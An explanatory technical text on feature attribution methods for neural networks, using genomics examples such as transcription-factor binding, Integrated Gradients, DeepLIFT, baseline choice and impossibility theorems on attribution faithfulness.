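# Feature attribution as scientific evidence: faithfulness, noise and computational cost

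## What attribution scores are and how scientists use them

Feature attribution methods are methods for explaining how a trained machine-learning model arrived at a particular prediction. The model is a function f that turns an input x, a list of numbers called "features", into a prediction f(x). An attribution method gives each feature an attribution score, a number for its part in that prediction. A large positive score means the feature pushed the prediction up, a negative score means it pulled the prediction down, and a score near zero means it made little difference. In a photograph the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. This is why the scores are commonly called an "attribution map", even when the input is not a picture.

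The models that predict best are often the hardest to understand. A deep neural network can pass its input through thousands or millions of fitted parameters, too many for a person to trace. Engineers adopted attribution to examine such models, and scientists then began to treat the scores as evidence about genes, molecules or the climate.

### A network that predicts where a protein binds

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA at particular places and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, trained neural networks to predict this binding from DNA alone. Each network takes a stretch of 200 DNA letters and returns the predicted probability that a given protein binds there. The training examples came from ChIP-seq, a laboratory technique that isolates a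 protein together with the DNA attached to it and then sequences that DNA. The positive examples were stretches where ChIP-seq had detected the protein, and the negatives were an equal number of stretches of accessible DNA from the same cell type where it had not.

A network takes numbers as input, so the DNA letters must be converted. One-hot encoding writes each letter as four numbers, with A as (1, 0, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0, 0), G as (0, 0, 1, 0) and T as (0, 0, 0, 1). A stretch of 200 letters becomes a table of 800 numbers. The simpler code A = 1, C = 2, G = 3, T = 4 would make T four times as large as A, which has no biological meaning.

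A good network should detect motifs, which are short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind. The protein GATA1 binds a pattern of about six letters and tolerates considerable variation in it, while the protein CTCF binds a longer and more distinctive one. Because proteins also bind inexact matches, biologists write a motif as a table with a weight for each of the four letters at each position. Finding a motif in a sequence does not establish that the protein binds there, because transcription factors occupy only a small fraction of their potential sites in the genome, as Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChromBPNet*. The surrounding letters also matter, and attribution is one way to find out which of them affect the network's prediction.

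One way to score each of the 800 numbers is to compute its gradient, which measures how steeply the prediction would rise or fall if that number grew by a tiny amount. These gradients are the saliency scores, and a single pass (one run of the model forward and backward) yields all of them. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two popular methods, average many such gradients. For DNA, the gradient describes a change that cannot happen, since no molecule contains a letter that is 1.01 parts A.

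In silico mutagenesis (ISM) tests single-letter substitutions, which can occur in real DNA. The researcher replaces each letter with each of the other three, one at a time, runs the network on each altered sequence, and records how the prediction changes. A 200-letter sequence has 600 altered versions, so ISM takes 601 forward passes, including one for the original. Suppose the network gives a sequence a binding probability of 0.92. Changing a G in the middle of a motif to a T lowers it to 0.35, an effect of −0.57, whereas a change eighty letters away lowers it only to 0.91. The researcher then checks whether the letters with large effects together spell a known motif.

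ISM gives the network only real DNA letters, so it avoids a kind of noise that Majdandzic and colleagues note in gradients, which comes from inputs no DNA could produce. But ISM can underestimate the importance of repeated motifs. If a sequence holds two copies of a motif and the network needs only one, breaking either copy leaves the prediction unchanged, and both get scores near zero. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, describe a similar underestimate for networks that store the same feature redundantly in several neurons.

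### From a score to a claim about nature

A researcher might see high scores over a GATA motif in the attribution map for one sequence and conclude that this motif drives GATA1 binding. Going from the network's scores to this conclusion about cells takes four steps, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

1. **From nature to data.** ChIP-seq records which fragments of DNA came out of the test tube with the protein, and that is not quite the same thing as binding in a living cell. The choice of negatives matters as well. A network that only has to tell GATA1 sites from other open DNA gains little by learning what all open DNA has in common.

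2. **From data to model.** Training rewards any pattern that separates positives from negatives, whether or not it is a cause. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, a critique of how genomics evaluates these methods, name GC content (the share of letters that are G or C) as a pattern that can predict regulatory activity without corresponding to any functional element. Watson (2021), in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, retells a well-known medical case. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had improved their survival.

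3. **From model to scores.** The attribution method has to compress the behaviour of a complicated function into one number per feature, and it can get this wrong. ISM on the sequence with two motif copies is a failure of exactly this kind: the network depends on the motif and the scores do not show it.

4. **From scores back to nature.** Here the researcher passes from "the network's output depends on these letters" to "the protein depends on these letters". The direct check is an experiment, such as changing the motif in real DNA and measuring binding again.

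Most of the technical literature debates faithfulness, which concerns only the step from model to scores. A perfectly faithful map of the pneumonia network would correctly show that asthma lowers the network's predicted risk, but a doctor who took this as a fact about asthma could do real harm. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) make the same point about DNA models in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*. They argue that attributions help scientists generate hypotheses, and that a misleading interpretation may come from a model that generalises badly rather than from the interpretability method.

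Watson separates model-level explanation, which concerns what a fitted model does, from system-level explanation, which concerns the natural system behind it. He warns that researchers do not always make clear which they want. This choice affects the scores when, for example, two features nearly always occur together and a network uses only one of them. Chen and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two ways of computing scores. One gives credit only to features the model uses, so the unused feature gets none. The other follows the correlations in the data, so the unused feature shares the credit because it carries the same information. They concluded that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

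### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who call an attribution map "good" may mean any of four things.

| Property | Definition | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How well the scores match what this model's output actually depends on | The model itself |
| Plausibility | How well the scores match what an expert expects to see, whatever the model does | An expert, or a record of expert opinion |
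| Agreement with ground truth | How well the scores match a known cause in nature or in simulated data | Inputs whose true cause somebody already knows |
| Stability | How little the scores change after a slight change to the input or a retraining of the model | Repeated runs |

The contrast between faithfulness and plausibility comes largely from research on natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, discuss a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. Similarly, a biologist is unlikely to check an attribution map that looks right.

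An attribution method can easily be stable without being informative. A method that gives every letter of every sequence a score of 1 produces the same map however often someone retrains the network or edits the input, but that map contains no information.

An attribution map for an image can look plausible without being faithful to the model. An edge detector traces sharp boundaries in a picture and uses no trained model. Yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly similar to that of some saliency methods, and that it can highlight just those parts of an image that seem relevant to the model's answer. They concluded that visual inspection cannot distinguish such maps from ones that depend on the model.

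The DNA counterpart would be a short script that searches a sequence for the GATA motif and colours in every match. A biologist would find the result plausible, and it would often agree with ground truth, since GATA1 does bind such sites. But it would give no evidence about what a particular network has learned, because the script's output doesn't depend on the network.

Conversely, a faithful map can look wrong, and this case is harder to handle. If a network has learned to predict binding from GC content, a faithful map will spread small scores over Gs and Cs across the whole sequence without favoring the motif. To a biologist, this looks like a broken method. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that any measure that compares maps with prior human knowledge will unfairly penalize such an explanation, because the fault is in the model.

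Pampari and colleagues trained a network on data from ATAC-seq, an assay that finds open DNA using Tn5, an enzyme that cuts into it. For each region, the network predicted the total number of cuts and how they would be distributed over the individual letters. Attribution scores for the total highlighted motifs of known proteins, including CTCF and SP1, while scores for the distribution highlighted many letters that matched no known protein. When the researchers clustered these unmatched stretches into patterns, the most prominent ones resembled the sequences that Tn5 prefers to cut. They then trained a second network only on background regions, where open DNA and bound proteins should play no part. In an example region, its scores highlighted many of the same unmatched letters but not the CTCF motif. The first network's scores were very probably faithful, because it had learned the enzyme's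 preferences along with the biology. The researchers therefore needed to model the enzyme separately rather than change the scores.

Measuring agreement with ground truth requires a case where the answer is known. Majdandzic and colleagues created 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, where each positive sequence contained three to five motifs drawn from a small core set and each negative sequence contained motifs drawn from a larger background pool. Because they had planted the motifs, they knew which letters should matter. A mismatch is still ambiguous, because the method may have misrepresented what the network used, or the network may have relied on only some of the planted motifs.

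With real DNA, researchers compare high-scoring letters with binding sites from databases. The raw percentage of overlap is hard to interpret because some high random scores will also fall on the motif by chance, more often when the motif is long or the sequence is short. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) reports that this chance level varies 3.6-fold across 268 transcription factors, so the same overlap can be good for one protein and poor for another.

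Stability and faithfulness can conflict. Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting values may end up relying on different features, in which case faithful attribution maps of the two should differ. A method that returned the same map for both would look stable but would be wrong about at least one of them.

Of the four, faithfulness is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a list of what a network actually depends on to compare the scores with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers studying language models rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and give results that can vary between tasks and models. The usual proxy in genomics is to mask the high-scoring letters and check whether the prediction falls.

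### What rests on the scores

In genomics, attribution scores are most often used to find motifs. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, measured open DNA in 817,740 cells from 12 human fetal organs and trained networks for 189 cell types. They scored every letter with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each input with a reference sequence. A clustering program then grouped the high-scoring stretches into 508 motifs, 38 of which resembled nothing in existing databases. The scores therefore determined which motifs entered the catalogue, and so which pairs of motifs are worth testing in the laboratory. For 67 of 138 composite motifs, the networks predicted that the parts have a stronger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

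One entry in the list has good independent support. The networks learned a spacing of five letters between two motifs in a known element, which matches the spacing X-ray crystallography had already shown in the bound proteins. Most of the unfamiliar motifs have no such check. The computer tests of the motif pairs used the same networks that had produced the scores, so an error in the networks would affect both.

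Scientists also use attribution scores to rank disease variants. Genetic studies link thousands of regions of the genome to diseases, but neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible. Liu and colleagues kept variants that statistical analysis had already marked as probably causal and that also fell inside a motif their scores had identified. This left 28 variants in DNA that is open only in fetal cells, and 80 in DNA open in both fetal and adult cells. One of the 28, associated with asthma, is in a motif for the protein NRF1 in fetal lung macrophages. The network predicted that the risk version makes the DNA there less accessible, and separate data link the same version to lower activity of a nearby gene in adult lungs. The researchers say it remains unclear how this would lead to asthma.

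Scientists use the scores here to decide how to spend laboratory time. A false alarm wastes an experiment. A causal variant whose motif got a low score drops off the list, and nobody is likely to notice.

Scientists also use scores to audit models, as when scores revealed Tn5's preferences and the decision was whether to trust a network or retrain it. An audit requires much less than a discovery, because only the step from model to scores has to hold. Finding a new motif or a causal variant requires all four steps to hold. Watson observes that discovery has been the dominant use of these methods in genomics.

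More careful scores also take more computing. For each sequence and each network, a gradient needs one pass. ISM needs 601 passes for the 200-letter network and would need 6,343 for the 2,114-letter inputs of Liu and colleagues. The practical questions are how often attribution scores are faithful enough to support decisions like these, and how much computing it takes to make them so.

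## How gradient-based methods compute their scores

Gradient-based methods all start from the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature, but they differ in where they measure that slope and what they multiply it by. In a model small enough to work out by hand, these choices can change a feature's score from zero to half of the prediction.

It describes the case in which ISM scores both copies of a motif near zero, because either copy, here called a site, is enough for the protein to bind. Let x₁ be 1 if site 1 is present and 0 if it is missing, and let x₂ do the same for site 2. The model is

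f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The network predicts 1 (bound) if at least one site is present and 0 if both are missing. The sequence to explain has both sites, so the input is (1, 1) and the prediction is 1. The baseline, the reference input for comparison, is (0, 0), and its prediction is 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used the same network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to explain why they developed DeepLIFT.

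### Slopes at the input

Saliency is the plain gradient. The score of feature i is

saliencyᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at the input x

A saliency score is the slope of the prediction with respect to one feature, which measures how the prediction would respond to a tiny change in that feature at this particular input. The backward pass computes these slopes layer by layer with the chain rule. Some researchers keep only the absolute value and lose the sign. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is 2 at the input, well past the ceiling of 1, so a tiny change to either site leaves the prediction at 1 and both saliency scores are 0.

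Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value of the feature:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input gives the amount each feature would contribute if the model were linear, with the slopes it has at this input. The scores are exact when the model is linear. For f = 2x₁ + 5x₂, the scores at (1, 1) are 2 and 5, which add up to the prediction of 7. For the redundant sites, both scores are 1 × 0 = 0.

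Multiplying by the input can also inflate a score. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If a model computes ReLU(x − 10), the output and the score are both 0 at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, but the slope has jumped to 1 and the score to 10.01. When Shrikumar and colleagues tested the methods on simulated DNA, such jumps gave weak matches to a motif unduly high scores.

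### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the flat spot by measuring slopes all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Integrated Gradients (IG) gives feature i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In practice, the computer divides the line between them into steps, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the difference between input and baseline. More steps give a closer approximation but take more computation.

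For the redundant sites, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where the model computes min(1, 2α). The slope for each site is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5 and each site gets a score of 0.5. IG divides the change in the prediction among the features when all of them move together from baseline to input.

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find a test that separates a bad attribution method from a bad model or unnatural test inputs, so they wrote down axioms that a method ought to satisfy and chose this formula to meet them. Satisfying the axioms does not by itself make a score faithful.

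The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), the prediction at each point on the line from x′ to x.

1. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes measured at that point.
2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ.

The proof holds for ReLU networks because their sharp corners make up a negligible part of the line. It also implies that if the computed scores do not add up to roughly the right total, the line needs to be divided into more steps.

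**Sensitivity** requires a non-zero score for a feature when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their predictions differ. It also requires a zero score for any feature the function does not depend on. Saliency fails the first requirement. For f(x) = min(1, x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the prediction rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is 0, so saliency gives x a score of zero. IG meets the requirement because its scores sum to the difference in predictions (completeness), and the one changed feature receives all of that difference.

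**Implementation invariance** requires that two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores, even if their internal structure differs. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for the scores to differ for that reason. IG satisfies this requirement because it uses only the gradients of the function.

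These axioms do not determine the path. If site 1 moves from 0 to 1 before site 2 starts to move, site 1 gets the full score of 1 and site 2 gets 0. These scores still sum to the correct total. For fixed endpoints, the path affects only how the total is divided between features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. It is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

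### DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP

The reference sequence in DeepLIFT is a baseline under another name. The method runs the network on the reference and on the input and records how much each internal unit changes. Then it works backward from the output with multipliers in place of slopes. For a unit with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets

multiplier = change in the unit's output ÷ change in the unit's input

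For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. A feature's total multiplier mᵢ is the product of the multipliers along each route from the feature to the output, summed over all routes. The feature's score is mᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

The redundant-sites model is a network with one ReLU, since min(1, x₁ + x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At the baseline the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1. At the input (1, 1) it receives −1 and outputs 0. Its input fell by 2 and its output by 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. Each site enters the ReLU with weight −1, and the ReLU's output enters the prediction with weight −1, so each site's total multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each site changes by 1 from the baseline, so it gets a score of 0.5, the same as with IG. DeepLIFT traces the difference between two predictions back to the features by having each unit pass its change on in proportion.

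Its scores add up to the difference in predictions, as IG's do, but they can depend on the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that compute the same function:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for network A, and 2 and −1 for network B. Integrated gradients (IG) gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

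Gradient SHAP, also called expected gradients, replaces the single baseline with many. It draws a baseline x′ at random from a set of real examples, picks a random point on the line from x′ to x, and computes the slope there. It repeats this and averages:

scoreᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

Suppose that eight of ten background sequences have neither site, one has only site 1 and one has only site 2. With any of the first eight as the baseline, IG gives each site a score of 0.5. For the other two, the prediction is already 1 at the baseline and stays there, so both sites score 0. The average is 0.4 per site, and the total of 0.8 equals the prediction of 1 minus the average background prediction of 0.2. Gradient SHAP therefore shows what sets this input apart from a typical background example.

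### How zero and one half can both be right

For the two redundant sites, the gradient is 0, removing either site alone changes the prediction by 0, and IG gives each site 0.5. All three results are correct, because they measure different properties of the function. The gradient is the slope at (1, 1). Removing the first site moves the input to (0, 1), where the prediction is still 1. IG measures how much each site contributes as both move together from missing to present. The prediction rises by 1 along that path, and the sites contribute equally to the rise.

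The removal score and the IG score are useful for different decisions. A geneticist who wants to know whether a patient's mutation in site 1 will stop the protein from binding should use the removal score, which is 0 because the model predicts that the protein will still bind. A researcher who wants a catalogue of motifs should use IG, because a score of 0 would keep both sites out of the catalogue. A zero is misleading only when the reader takes it to mean that the prediction does not depend on the sites. Removing both at once would lower the prediction from 1 to 0, which no test of a single site can reveal. A reader might also conclude from IG's 0.5 that breaking site 1 would halve the prediction, when breaking it alone would leave the prediction unchanged.

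Now suppose the protein binds only if both sites are present, so that f = x₁ × x₂. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this function as its running example. At (1, 1) the slope for each site is 1, and removing either site lowers the prediction by 1, so the removal scores add up to 2, twice the prediction. IG again gives each site 0.5, so with this baseline its scores are the same whether either site is enough or both are needed. A researcher who wants to know how the sites work together needs the removal scores as well.

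### Choosing a baseline

IG's scores for both models change if the baseline already contains one of the sites. The input is (1, 1) throughout.

| Baseline | Either site is enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Both sites must be present: x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), neither site | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (1, 0), only site 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| (0, 1), only site 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Every row uses the same model and prediction but a different baseline, and each set of scores is correct for its own baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input also has a baseline, because multiplying by xᵢ amounts to measuring the difference from zero.

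For DNA, the simplest baseline has four zeros at every position, which represents no letter at all. The network never saw such an input in training. Another option is to fill every position with the background frequencies of the letters. Shrikumar and colleagues used 0.3 for A, 0.2 for C, 0.2 for G and 0.3 for T in their simulations, matching the frequencies they had used to generate the sequences. They also got sensible results by shuffling the letters of each sequence several times and averaging the scores over the shuffled copies. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* (Movva, Greenside and colleagues, 2019) used shuffles that keep the number of each pair of neighbouring letters the same.

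The effect of a shuffled baseline is easiest to see in a network that outputs the GC content of its input. With an all-zeros baseline, every G and C gets the same positive score, and the scores add up to the GC content. A shuffled copy has the same GC content as the original, so the two predictions are equal and the scores add up to zero, with the Gs and Cs positive and the As and Ts negative. A shuffled baseline is therefore good for finding motifs, because the total leaves out whatever the network gets from composition alone, but poor for measuring how much of a prediction comes from composition.

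Real background sequences used as baselines, such as open DNA where the protein does not bind, show how the bound sequence differs from its surroundings. A motif that many of them also contain gets a lower score, as the two sites did with Gradient SHAP. Wang and colleagues report that there is still no agreed guideline for choosing a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and gives a prediction near zero. The prediction is easy to check for any DNA model, but it is harder to establish that a sequence carries no signal, since a random one can contain a motif by chance.

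A model that predicts a trait from genetic variants usually receives, for each variant, the number of copies of one version that a person carries, which is 0, 1 or 2. An all-zeros baseline is therefore possible at every variant, but its meaning depends on which version the researchers count. Suppose each copy of version A adds 0.3 cm to predicted height compared with version B, and a person carries one copy of each. If the researchers count A, the baseline is a person with two copies of B, and the variant's score is +0.3 cm. If they count B, the baseline is a person with two copies of A, and the score is −0.3 cm, even though the person's genotype and predicted height are the same.

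Using the population average as the baseline removes this dependence. If 40% of the copies in the population are version A, the average person has 0.8 copies of A and 1.2 of B. The score is (1 − 0.8) × 0.3 = 0.06 cm if the researchers count A, and (1 − 1.2) × (−0.3) = 0.06 cm if they count B. Nobody carries 0.8 copies, though, and in a model with interactions between variants, the prediction for such an average person may mean little. Drawing baselines from real people, as Gradient SHAP does, avoids this problem. But if those people come from a population with different variant frequencies, part of each score will reflect that difference.

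### What other baselines found in RNA splicing

In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) measured how much the baseline and the path matter on a real problem, predicting RNA splicing. In splicing, a cell cuts up the RNA copy of a gene and joins selected pieces, called exons. The researchers trained a network to predict how often a given exon would be included in six mouse tissues, using 1,357 features such as motif counts and how well evolution has conserved the surrounding sequence. Zero is a strange value for several of these features, such as exon length, since no exon has length 0.

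They grouped closely related features into 781 sets and tested which sets had higher scores for exons with brain-specific splicing than for a random selection of exons. They compared three main baselines:

- all zeros;
- an approximately average exon, produced by an autoencoder (a network that compresses its inputs into fewer numbers and reconstructs them);
- typical examples of exons that every tissue always includes, chosen for being close to the median.

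They also replaced the straight line with curved paths that stay closer to real data. Some paths run through a chain of similar real exons, and others through the autoencoder's compressed version of the data.

| Baseline | Significant feature sets, straight line | Significant feature sets, curved paths |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 24, 85 and 488 |
| Average exon from the autoencoder | 73 | 354 to 534 |
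| Typical always-included exons | 621 | Similar numbers |

The original version of IG found no sets, and plain gradients found 3. The choice of path made a large difference with the all-zeros baseline but very little with typical always-included exons as the baseline. At least for this network, a sensible baseline gave most of the improvement that the more elaborate paths were meant to give.

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list of features is not necessarily better. Nobody knows the true list of features for brain splicing, so they could not count false positives directly. When they compared two random groups of exons, no feature passed the test, which suggests that the test does not find features where there are no real differences. They also trained new networks on only the selected features. Accuracy levelled off at about 70 to 100 feature sets, and the versions of the method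 that found more all performed about equally well. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the all-zeros baseline with a straight-line path missed important features, but it does little to show whether 621 sets are better than 73.

With these scores, the method also identified a motif for A1CF, a protein known mainly for its part in editing RNA, in exons with liver-specific splicing. Mice without the *A1cf* gene had altered splicing in the liver, and the affected exons overlapped significantly with the liver-specific ones. Separate binding data showed that the protein binds near many of these exons. Jha and colleagues add that the all-zeros problem may not be universal, since IG had done about as well as mutagenesis in other researchers' work on protein binding to DNA.

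### When the methods agree and what a disagreement means

Several of the methods are equivalent under certain conditions. In a linear model, gradient times input, IG and DeepLIFT give the same scores if the baseline is zero. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient times input is IG with a zero baseline and a single step. Gradient SHAP with one baseline is IG.

DeepLIFT is more loosely related to IG. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a one-step approximation of IG, because it replaces the gradient at each unit with the unit's average gradient between the baseline and the input. The approximation was usually good in the paper's experiments but failed in recurrent networks that multiply internal signals together. Sarpong and Commey state more formally that the two methods agree for networks made only of weighted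 sums and steadily rising units such as ReLUs, with one fixed baseline, in the limit where the input is very close to the baseline. The result is weak for genomics because real sequences are far from any of the usual baselines, and very close to the baseline both methods reduce to the gradient times a small difference. Network B above satisfies the other conditions, yet the two methods gave different scores for it. A table in Sarpong and Commey's survey also lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant, but the pair of networks above is a counterexample.

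IG can also disagree with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input. Suppose a model computes min(x₁, x₂). With input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective.

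Shrikumar and colleagues wanted both features to get credit when an output depends on two signals and one of them limits it. They planted motifs for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 in simulated DNA and trained a network to recognise, among other things, sequences with both. Gradient times input, IG and the Rescale rule occasionally missed TAL1. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, corrected this when they applied it to the network's last layer. The comparison favours RevealCancel because they tested their own method on simulated data, but IG's omission follows directly from its formula whenever one signal limits the output.

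Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six methods to the same predictions on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between their scores. Sarpong and Commey argue that a researcher can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the methods share the same baseline, path and way of removing features. Otherwise the disagreement reflects the researcher's own choices. Giving both methods the same baseline is therefore a good first step when comparing heat maps from different software packages.

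It is too strict as a general rule, however, because disagreement between methods with known differences can be informative. The gradient is measured at the input, while IG averages gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input. For the redundant sites, a gradient score of 0 and an IG score of 0.5 mean that the prediction depends on the sites somewhere along the line but has already levelled off at the input. The researcher can confirm this by removing both sites at once.

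## Why formal axioms do not make a score faithful

Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the correct total. A reader can still draw a false conclusion about the model from such scores, even when the model has only one feature.

When a model has only one feature, every complete method gives that feature the same score, f(x) − f(x′). Take f(x) = sin(2πx), with baseline 0 and input 1. The prediction is 0 at both points, so the score is 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. But the slope at the input is 2π, about 6.3, and raising x from 1 to 1.05 raises the prediction from 0 to 0.31.

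For f(x) = x(3 − 2x), with the same baseline and input, the prediction rises from 0 to 1 and the score is +1. But the curve peaks at x = 0.75 and has a slope of −1 at x = 1. Someone who wanted a higher prediction and raised x to 1.1 because the score is positive would get 0.88, whereas lowering x to 0.9 would give 1.08.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this kind of failure affects a family of methods that includes IG and SHAP, the popular software for estimating Shapley values.

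### The premises of the theorem

The theorem concerns counterfactual model behaviour, meaning what the model would output on other inputs. Many practical uses of attribution depend on this. A loan applicant wants to know which change would get the loan approved, a task known as algorithmic recourse. A geneticist who asks which DNA letter to edit to make a gene more active also has a recourse problem. A hospital wants to know whether its model relies on a spurious feature, such as which scanner took the image.

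Bilodeau and colleagues treat each such question as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model. One hypothesis might be that the prediction falls as the feature increases near the input, and the other that it rises. The researcher applies some rule to the attribution scores to choose between the hypotheses. If "rises" counts as the positive answer, the rule's sensitivity is the probability that it returns "rises" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it returns "falls" when that is true. Each is the worst case over all models for which the corresponding hypothesis holds.

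A researcher who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two add up to 1 whatever percentage the researcher picks. The theorem shows that, for scores from a complete and linear method, no rule can raise the sum above 1.

Here, scores are complete if they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over one or more baselines; SHAP can use many. Linearity requires that when a model is the sum of other models, its scores are the sums of theirs. IG and SHAP satisfy linearity and give a feature no credit from a function that ignores it. So if a model has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model, and the one-feature argument applies to each feature separately.

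The argument also requires two assumptions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that take one shape near the input and a compensating shape further away, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Completeness and linearity can coexist, since IG has both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a paper about correlated features and retraining, incorrectly cites the theorem as a proof that they cannot.

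### Two models with the same score

The proof uses pairs of models that behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same score. In one simple pair, the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the question is whether the prediction rises or falls as x increases from 0.9 to 1.1.

- Model A is f(x) = x. It rises through the input with a slope of 1.
- Model B climbs steeply to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls with a slope of −1. As a formula, f(x) = (11/9)x − (20/9) × ReLU(x − 0.9).

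Both models predict 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives both a score of 1. A researcher who sees that score must treat the two models alike. If the researcher answers "rises" with probability p on seeing a score of 1, the answer is right for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. The worst-case sensitivity is therefore at most p and the worst-case specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1. Knowing the prediction doesn't help, because it is also 1 for both models.

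The example depends on each assumption. Model B's rise between 0 and 0.9 offsets its fall near the input. A baseline of 0.95 would exclude that rise. The score would then be f(1) − f(0.95), which is +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, so its sign would be correct. If the class contained only straight lines, it would not include model B, and a positive score would always mean a rising prediction. But B needs just two ReLU units, so almost any network in use is rich enough to represent it.

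Saliency does not satisfy the completeness axiom, but it distinguishes the two models because their slopes are +1 and −1. It fails in other cases, such as the saturated motifs, which received a saliency of zero.

The theorem does not rule out using IG to estimate the effect of returning a feature to its baseline value. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a feature's IG score equals the amount the prediction would drop if that feature returned to baseline. A biologist who asks what a motif contributes compared with background DNA is asking nearly this question. The same score is not reliable evidence about a smaller change or a change in another direction. When features interact, the score need not equal even the effect of returning to baseline, as the redundant motif sites showed.

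### Trained networks and worst cases

A defender of IG can fairly object that nobody trained model B. The theorem shows that a rule based on scores must fail for some model in the class, but a researcher cares about one trained network. If the predictions of trained networks seldom reverse direction between the baseline and the input, a positive score will usually mean a rising prediction.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend their analysis from the worst case to averages over models. An average requires a distribution that specifies how likely each model is, and the pair above shows how much the result depends on it. If A and B are equally likely, a rule based on the score is right half the time. If training produces A nine times as often as B, the answer "rises" is right 90% of the time. The scores are then useful because of how often training produces each model, information that the scores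 do not contain.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out which facts of this sort are enough. They start from the set of functions that the model might be, given what the researcher already knows and the prediction at one input. Then they keep only the functions that would have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is strictly less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels.

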